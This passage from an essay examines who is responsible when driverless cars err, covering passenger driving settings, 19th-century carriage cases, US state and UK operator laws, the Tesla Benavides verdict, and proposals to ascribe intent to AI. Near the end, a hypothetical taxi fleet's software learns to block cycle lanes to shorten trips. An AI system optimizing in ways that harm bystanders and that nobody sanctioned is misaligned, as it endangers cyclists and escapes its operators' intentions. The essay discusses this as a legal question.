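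On the ride home, the passenger supplies the plan, and the car can keep responding to it while she sleeps. The more immediate reasons for what the car does come from the engineers and the traffic rules. A taxi can therefore be under meaningful human control even if nobody on board is awake. A supervised private car could be under less. Suppose its driver doesn't know that it sometimes misses cyclists, and has one second to take over when it does. We can't trace the crash to her in the way the theory requires, even though she is holding the wheel. We would have to trace it to somebody at the company, and if nobody there understood the problem either, the car was not under meaningful human control.

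The sleeping riders show that a destination is only part of a passenger's plan. Kasendar presumably meant to go to bed, not to spend an hour in a parked car. The car had taken him where he asked to go, but getting him out required a remote assistant and several firefighters. In December 2025, a woman gave birth in a Waymo on her way to a hospital in San Francisco. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called to check on her and contacted 911. So a taxi service can respond to reasons the passenger never entered on the screen, but it may need people as well as software to do so.

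The theory gives less guidance when people's reasons conflict. A passenger in a hurry may want the car to squeeze past a cyclist who wants it to stay well back. The car should respond to the right person's reasons, but ordering reasons from immediate to distant doesn't determine whose should count. That takes a moral judgement, which is easy enough in this case but may not be in others. The theory also doesn't specify how to divide the blame when we can trace a crash to several people who understood the system.

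### Letting the passenger choose how the car drives

Passengers could have more influence if they could choose their car's driving style as well as its destination. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* uses "driving style" for such things as speed, braking, following distance, overtaking and responses to hazards. In *No wheel but a dial*, Himmelreich argues that passengers should have a say in how their car drives. He thinks the existing arguments for letting passengers choose fail, as do those for imposing the same settings on everyone, but he uses both to work out what a good scheme would have to achieve. He then proposes a design for passenger settings that he thinks would achieve it.

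Another argument for giving passengers a choice appeals to their autonomy. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* treats people's ability to determine driving tasks for themselves as one dimension of their autonomy. A nervous passenger may reasonably want the car to keep a longer distance, and refusing her seems high-handed if the longer distance makes no one else worse off.

Much of the debate has been about a rarer choice, whom the car should save if it can't avoid a crash. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports a survey in the UK and Japan in which driverless cars with a compulsory ethical setting, whichever it was, had fewer potential buyers than one with no setting specified. Letting people choose their own settings might therefore lead more of them to use driverless cars, which would save lives if those cars crash less often.

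*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* opposes letting people program their own cars because they would program them to save themselves and their families. In the earlier research it cites, 76 percent of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But their median willingness to buy, on a scale up to 100, was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and 50 for one that would protect them and their families. An everyday driving style can involve a milder form of the same conflict when it gets the passenger home sooner but makes a cyclist bear part of the risk.

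Suppose a driverless taxi offers a "calm" and a "brisk" setting. Brisk saves two minutes but raises the chance of badly injuring someone from one in ten million to two in ten million. If the screen shows the passenger both effects and she picks brisk, she knowingly doubles a risk to other people to save two minutes, so she seems to share responsibility for the added risk, though not for the risk that calm would also have carried. If the screen shows only the time saved, she is much less responsible, since she can reasonably expect a company to warn her if a setting is dangerous.

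In another version of Kiener's story of Carol and Dan, Dan is supposed to monitor the car and has chosen its driving parameters, but he doesn't know that his settings can make it accelerate in certain situations. The car crashes, and either his settings or an anomaly in Carol's software would alone have been enough to cause the crash. Kiener thinks both Dan and Carol are fully answerable, although neither is to blame. The taxi passenger has less to do with the driving than Dan, because she isn't supposed to monitor it. But if she picked "brisk", the cyclist's family could sensibly ask her why, whereas they would have nothing to ask the passenger who only tapped "home".

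Falling asleep afterwards wouldn't excuse the passenger. Like the drunk driver, she would be responsible for what she did while she could still choose. But this would make her responsible only for choosing the brisk setting, not for failing to notice the cyclist.

Holding the passenger partly responsible doesn't have to make the company less responsible. The company designed the brisk setting, knows how often each setting leads to a crash, and could withdraw brisk overnight. When a passenger tells an ordinary taxi driver to go faster, he can refuse, and we blame him if he speeds. A driverless taxi company can refuse in advance by not offering unsafe settings.

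Companies might still be tempted to use a menu of driving settings to shift blame onto the passenger, and the public might accept this, just as people blame the human more when a car has a manual mode. But if both settings are equally safe and differ only in how gently the car brakes for a red light, the passenger's choice is no reason to hold her responsible for a crash.

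## Whom does the law treat as the driver?

Courts already distinguished between choosing the destination and controlling the driving in the days of horse-drawn carriages. After a collision in 1879, an American trial judge told a jury that a passenger who orders a coachman to race through a crowded street may be liable if the coachman runs somebody down. The judge added that a passenger who only tells the coachman where to go isn't responsible for how he drives.

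### Passengers in hired carriages

The passenger in that case, a Mr. Hackett, hired a carriage during a day trip to Long Branch, New Jersey. He reached the railway station with time to spare, so he told the driver to go through a nearby park. The driver turned onto the railway track without checking properly for trains, and an engine hit the carriage. The railway seems to have been careless too, because its staff didn't ring the bell, blow the whistle or post a flagman.

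Hackett sued the railway. At the time, people couldn't recover any damages for an injury if their own carelessness had contributed to it, and the railway argued that the driver's carelessness counted as Hackett's. Hackett won, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Little v. Hackett* (1886). A driver's negligence counts against another person if that person is the driver's master, with the right to control how he works, but this driver's master was the stable keeper who employed him.

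The railway's argument had succeeded in the English case *Thorogood v. Bryan* (1849). A man stepped off an omnibus before it had stopped, and a rival omnibus ran over him. His widow sued the rival's owner and lost, because the jury could blame the man's own driver for not pulling up to the kerb. The judges treated a passenger as "identified" with his driver. One reasoned that the man had chosen his conveyance and had to take the consequences.

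If that were right, passengers would also have to compensate everyone their driver injured, and they couldn't sue the driver's employer for their own injuries. The U.S. Supreme Court found no worthwhile authority for either result. It called identifying the passenger with the driver "a gratuitous assumption" when the passenger had not personally cooperated with the driver or encouraged him. Two years later, in *The Bernina*, the House of Lords overruled *Thorogood*. Two ships had collided through the fault of both, and a passenger and an engineer on one of them had died. Neither of the two people had done anything wrong, so the fault of their own ship did not count against them.

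By 1892 the matter was settled enough for Morton, a Massachusetts judge, to dismiss *Thorogood* in a few lines in *Randolph v. O'Riordon*. The case concerned a family whose hired carriage had crashed on the way back from a grandchild's funeral. Morton observed that buying a passage from New York to Liverpool does not make a passenger the master of the ship's crew.

An English court applied the principle even when the hirer chose the streets. The city of Liverpool had hired a horse and driver from a Mrs. Dean for a water cart, and a city inspector told the driver which streets to water. When the driver damaged a carriage by driving badly, the court held that he was Mrs. Dean's servant and that the city wasn't liable. For purposes of liability, this favours SAE International's division of roles, which groups the route with the destination, over Nyholm's, which groups it with the driving.

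Of these cases, *Thorogood* comes closest to treating the passenger and the driver as a single party. Nyholm's view is much more moderate, since he holds the human in the car responsible only if she supervises it. The passenger in Köhler's example, who merely uses a taxi to get home, is in Hackett's position. But Hackett had a human driver, who had an employer. In a driverless taxi nobody sits in the driver's seat, so regulators and legislators have had to decide who or what counts as the driver.

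### A driver without hands or feet

In November 2015, Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how federal vehicle standards applied to a car it was designing without a steering wheel or pedals. The standards require certain controls to be within the driver's reach, and define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". Google suggested that "driver" might not apply to its car, or might refer to the driving system. For rules about where to put equipment, the "driver's position" could mean the left front seat.

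On February 4, 2016, NHTSA (2016) replied that it would treat the driving system as the driver. Because no occupant could drive the car, NHTSA considered it more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the ...". The letter concerned how a manufacturer certifies a design, so it had no bearing on who was to blame when one of Google's test cars hit the bus in Mountain View ten days later. NHTSA also limited the letter to the facts Google had described and warned that it might change its mind.

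Even for certification, treating the software as the driver didn't help Google much. One standard requires a foot control for the brakes, and another requires a headlamp switch that the driver can work with a simple movement of the hand or foot, but the driving system has no hands or feet. NHTSA told Google that an interpretation couldn't override such plain wording, so Google would need an exemption or a new rule. Warning lights have to be visible to the driver, so the software had to be able to detect them, and the agency had no test for that.

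The same letter describes the driving system as "an item of motor vehicle equipment", which is consistent with treating it as the driver. The standards contained the word "driver", so something had to fill that role, and a piece of equipment was the best candidate. Someone who thinks the car is merely a tool could agree with the whole letter.

### The same ride in four states

Suppose a passenger taps "home" in a driverless taxi, and the car makes an illegal U-turn on the way. Whom the law treats as the car's operator depends on the state and, in some states, on the year it happened.

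Under the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), the operator was the person who caused the technology to engage. The legislature amended the law in 2019, and under the current text, the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), the operator is the engaged driving system, unless the context requires otherwise.

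The amendment is the clearest reason not to treat a legal label as a finding about minds. If a car ran the same software before and after the amendment, its legal operator would have changed from a person to the software. The car's sensors, plans and stored destination would have stayed the same, and so would any intentions it had.

Texas law used to treat the owner of a self-driving car as its operator, but only for judging whether the car had obeyed traffic law. *S.B. No. 2807* made the driving system the operator for that purpose. The police must still send the citation to the owner or, if the car works under a state authorisation, to the company that holds it. The act took effect on September 1, 2025, and companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver have needed an authorisation since May 28, 2026, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles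 Regulatory Program*. A taxi company that owns its cars still receives the citation, although it is no longer the operator.

Parts of the Texas act read as if the car itself were a driver. For insurance purposes, an automated car counts as a ride-hailing company's driver. After a collision, the duties that Texas law places on drivers fall on the car, on a person acting for it, or on any human driver. Read literally, the act can therefore give a car a legal duty. But it lets a person carry out that duty on the car's behalf, so the act can work even if a car can't understand what a duty is.

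Arizona's rule is similar. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*, the system counts as the driver, when engaged, for judging compliance with traffic law. The law also treats the system as performing electronically any physical acts required of a driver, which avoids the difficulty Google faced because its system has no feet. Before a car can run without a human driver, a person or company must file a statement with the state, and whoever files it may be cited if the car breaks the law.

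California has kept a person or company as the operator. Under the California Vehicle Code's *Section § 38750*, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. The California DMV's regulations, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat someone who only orders the car and enters an address, such as by tapping "home", as a passenger. Under these regulations, passengers neither switch on the driving system nor operate the car. If the driver's seat is empty, the operator is therefore the company that switched the system on.

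Each of these rules resembles one of the philosophical readings of the ride, some more closely than others:

| Law | Who operates the car while the software drives | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2016 | Whoever engaged the system | A person uses the car as a tool or instrument |
| Florida, now | The driving system | The car acts alone |
| Texas, before September 2025 | The owner, for traffic law | The company drives, if it owns the car |
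| Texas, now | The driving system | The car acts alone |
| Arizona | The driving system, for traffic law | The car acts alone |
| California | The person in the driver's seat or, if it is empty, whoever engaged the system | The company drives, if it runs a driverless taxi |

None of the four states treats the passenger and the car as driving together. This isn't evidence against Nyholm, because legislators were deciding whose conduct to compare with the traffic rules and who should receive the citation, not whether the passenger and the car share intentions. But Texas and California, like SAE International, exclude the choice of destination from the dynamic driving task. This is similar to the distinction the judge drew for Hackett's jury.

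A single car could even have two operators. In 2025, Texas legislator Hopper's *H.B. No. 5117* proposed treating the manufacturer of the driving system as the operator, but only for deciding who is liable after a collision. Combined with Texas's current rule, this would have made the software the operator when the car ran a red light and the manufacturer the operator when it then hit someone. This makes sense as a way of allocating different legal burdens, though it would be absurd if "operator" meant whoever was really driving.

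### The U-turn in San Bruno

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a driverless Waymo made an illegal U-turn at a traffic light in front of them. They pulled it over and reported the "glitch" to a company representative through the car's speakers. Popular Science reports that they didn't write a ticket because, as the department explained on Facebook, "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'".

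California's vehicle code did give an empty car a legal operator, whoever had engaged the system. The problem was that a traffic citation had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence, as a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, and Waymo has no driving licence. If the car had parked illegally instead, the officers could have left a ticket on the windshield, because the registered owner pays parking fines. Popular Science puts Waymo's parking fines in San Francisco at $65,065 for 2024.

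Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. The Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the manufacturer has to fix. If the manufacturer can't fix the problem, or the violations continue, the department can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit.

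The notice carries no fine or points. Matthew Raifman, a traffic researcher at Berkeley, compared the arrangement to the regulation of power plants in an interview with Popular Science. Someone who pollutes their own backyard would probably just get a citation, he said, while a plant that exceeds its limits enters a long exchange with its regulator and may eventually lose its permit. Bryant Walker Smith called the new notices "an indirect mechanism" of enforcement.

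If the San Bruno car made its U-turn today, the officers could record it, but Waymo wouldn't have to pay anything. A human driver would face a penalty for a first offense. According to the Los Angeles Times, the new rules let the department limit where and how fast a company's cars drive, or how many it runs, if public safety requires it. Losing access to part of the road network would matter far more to a company of Waymo's size than a fine of a few hundred dollars, but the system depends on the department being willing to act.

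It also matters which company gets the notice. Walker Smith imagines one company developing the driving system, another putting it on a vehicle and a third buying the vehicles. For the same U-turn, California police would notify the manufacturer, a term that also covers a firm installing the technology in somebody else's car. Texas police would cite the authorisation holder or the owner, and Arizona police could cite whoever had filed the statement. If the software misread the junction, California's choice seems best, since the manufacturer can correct the error in every car. If the fleet operator hadn't cleaned the sensors, Texas police would be more likely to cite the company that made the mistake.

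Another of California's new rules treats the company much like a taxi firm that can radio its drivers. When firefighters or police need an area clear, they can send the manufacturer an electronic message, and it must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, the Los Angeles Times reports. The officials leave the company to work out how to move the cars. This fits well with the view that the company is the driver, but the rule would work just as well if each car were an agent that took orders.

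### When somebody still has to watch the road

Texas and California define a driving system as Level 3 or higher. These rules don't cover a private Level 2 car, which the human must supervise. The person behind the wheel remains its driver, though she isn't always the only one at fault.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla.

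The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's third was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company alone. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, overriding the system. The company said it would appeal.

People in the blame experiments also blamed the human more when a human and a machine both failed to avoid a pedestrian. One verdict can't confirm that pattern, and the punitive damages show that the jury was far from lenient towards the company. The jurors also didn't have to decide whether Autopilot was an agent, because the claims against Tesla concerned defective design and inadequate warnings, which are common complaints about ordinary products too.

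Britain is setting out the roles in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised self-driving car drives. The person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" while the system is driving. She must be ready to take over when the system signals, but prosecutors can't charge her with careless driving for what the car did before then. She still has other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee it.

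The British arrangement protects the human from blame for driving she didn't do and makes a company answerable for it, without calling the software a driver. This is close to the view that the company drives. The government is still introducing the Act in stages and plans to have the full set of regulations in late 2027, according to *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold. The government's draft safety principles, published in June 2026, would require the cars to drive at least as well as a competent human.

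Since September 3, 2026, Uber passengers in London have been able to book self-driving taxis that run on Wayve's software, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. Suppose one of these taxis hits a cyclist. An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay without proof of anyone's negligence if the car was driving itself. A car counts as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it.

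The safety driver's job is to monitor the car, so Anthony Gold thinks the 2018 Act would probably not cover most crashes of this kind. This depends on the car's operating mode and the driver's duties, not just on whether someone is in the seat. If the Act doesn't apply, the cyclist may have to show that the safety driver missed a reasonable chance to intervene, or that the software or the brakes were defective. The result is odd because the company puts a human in the car to protect people like her, but his presence can make it harder for her to get compensation.

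The London taxi also shows that the legal question has little to do with the software. Two taxis could run identical programs and make the same turn while a person has to watch the road in only one of them. On Anthony Gold's reading, only the other taxi is driving itself. Any intentions the cars have can't depend on whether someone in the front seat has a duty to pay attention.

### Should courts treat a machine's conduct as intentional?

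A U-turn can be illegal even if nobody meant to make it. For this reason, most rules about self-driving cars don't need to account for intention, but other areas of law do, including much of criminal law and contract law. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that courts should sometimes treat what an AI system does as intentional, without deciding whether it has a mind and without making it a legal person.

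Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never depended only on what a person is thinking. In a well-known American case, a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable buyer. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, although a corporation has no mind. Gervais and Nay conclude that intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and that the useful question is when to apply it to machines.

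They suggest five factors, which would apply to a self-driving car roughly as follows:

- **Autonomy:** the car chooses its own manoeuvres, without a human approving each one.
- **Persistence:** when a street is closed, it finds another way to the same house.
- **Reliance:** its makers design it so that people will trust it.
- **Opacity:** even the engineers may be unable to explain why it braked late.
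- **Context:** it drives among people it could kill, some of them children.

To test for persistence, Gervais and Nay told an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system, then removed files, broke permissions and corrupted settings while it worked. In fifty trials the agent often changed its method but never its goal, even when it gave up. Courts treat such behaviour in people as a sign of purpose. Gervais and Nay don't claim that the agent wanted a web server, and fifty attempts at one task can't show how AI systems behave in general. But the result fits what a car's routing software does every day.

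One objection to the proposal is that a court that ascribes intentions to the car, and attaches legal consequences to them, seems to be treating the car as a person in effect. Gervais and Nay reply that a court would ascribe intent for one purpose at a time, so conduct could count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. The car would gain no right to sue or own property. Above all, the people and companies behind it would bear the responsibility. This seems a good answer, and the Texas act supports it, since under the act the software is the operator but a company still gets the citation.

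Courts may not need the machine's intent at all. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks. They say the law can either ascribe intentions to such agents or hold somebody to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. The second approach is simpler for a car that brakes too late, because the cyclist's lawyer can ask whether a careful company would have released that software, rather than what the car was trying to do.

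The lawsuit that Gervais and Nay use to illustrate their approach can support either side. After a fourteen-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot killed himself, his family sued Character.AI, the company behind it. The court let the case go forward without treating the chatbot as a person, and the chatbot's lack of consciousness was no obstacle. But the court did so by looking at the company's design choices and at what the company should have foreseen, which Ayres and Balkin could also have recommended.

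In a traffic accident case, even a court that accepted all five factors would usually find that the car had intended something harmless. The car's persistence is evidence that it intended to reach the house, but not that it intended to hit the cyclist. Under most of the formal definitions of intent, the collision would be a side effect, because hitting the cyclist was never part of the plan.

Two of the factors aren't evidence of intention in the ordinary sense. A roulette wheel is hard to predict but doesn't intend to land on red, and a car doesn't acquire new purposes by driving past a school. Gervais and Nay can accept this, because they say explicitly that the factors justify treating conduct as intentional and don't establish that it was. A judgment that a car acted intentionally would therefore reflect the court's reasons for assigning responsibility, and philosophers couldn't cite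 it as evidence that cars have intentions.

The proposal would matter most where a machine benefits its company by doing something no employee chose. Suppose a taxi fleet's software learns that stopping in cycle lanes shortens trips, and the cars start doing so all over the city. No engineer chose this, so the company could say it never meant to block the lanes. Gervais and Nay would let a court attribute the cars' persistent behaviour to the company as deliberate, which could justify a heavier penalty than carelessness would. This would help in the first few weeks. After that, once cyclists have complained and the police have sent notices, the company knows what its cars are doing, and a court can judge it on its own decision to let them continue.
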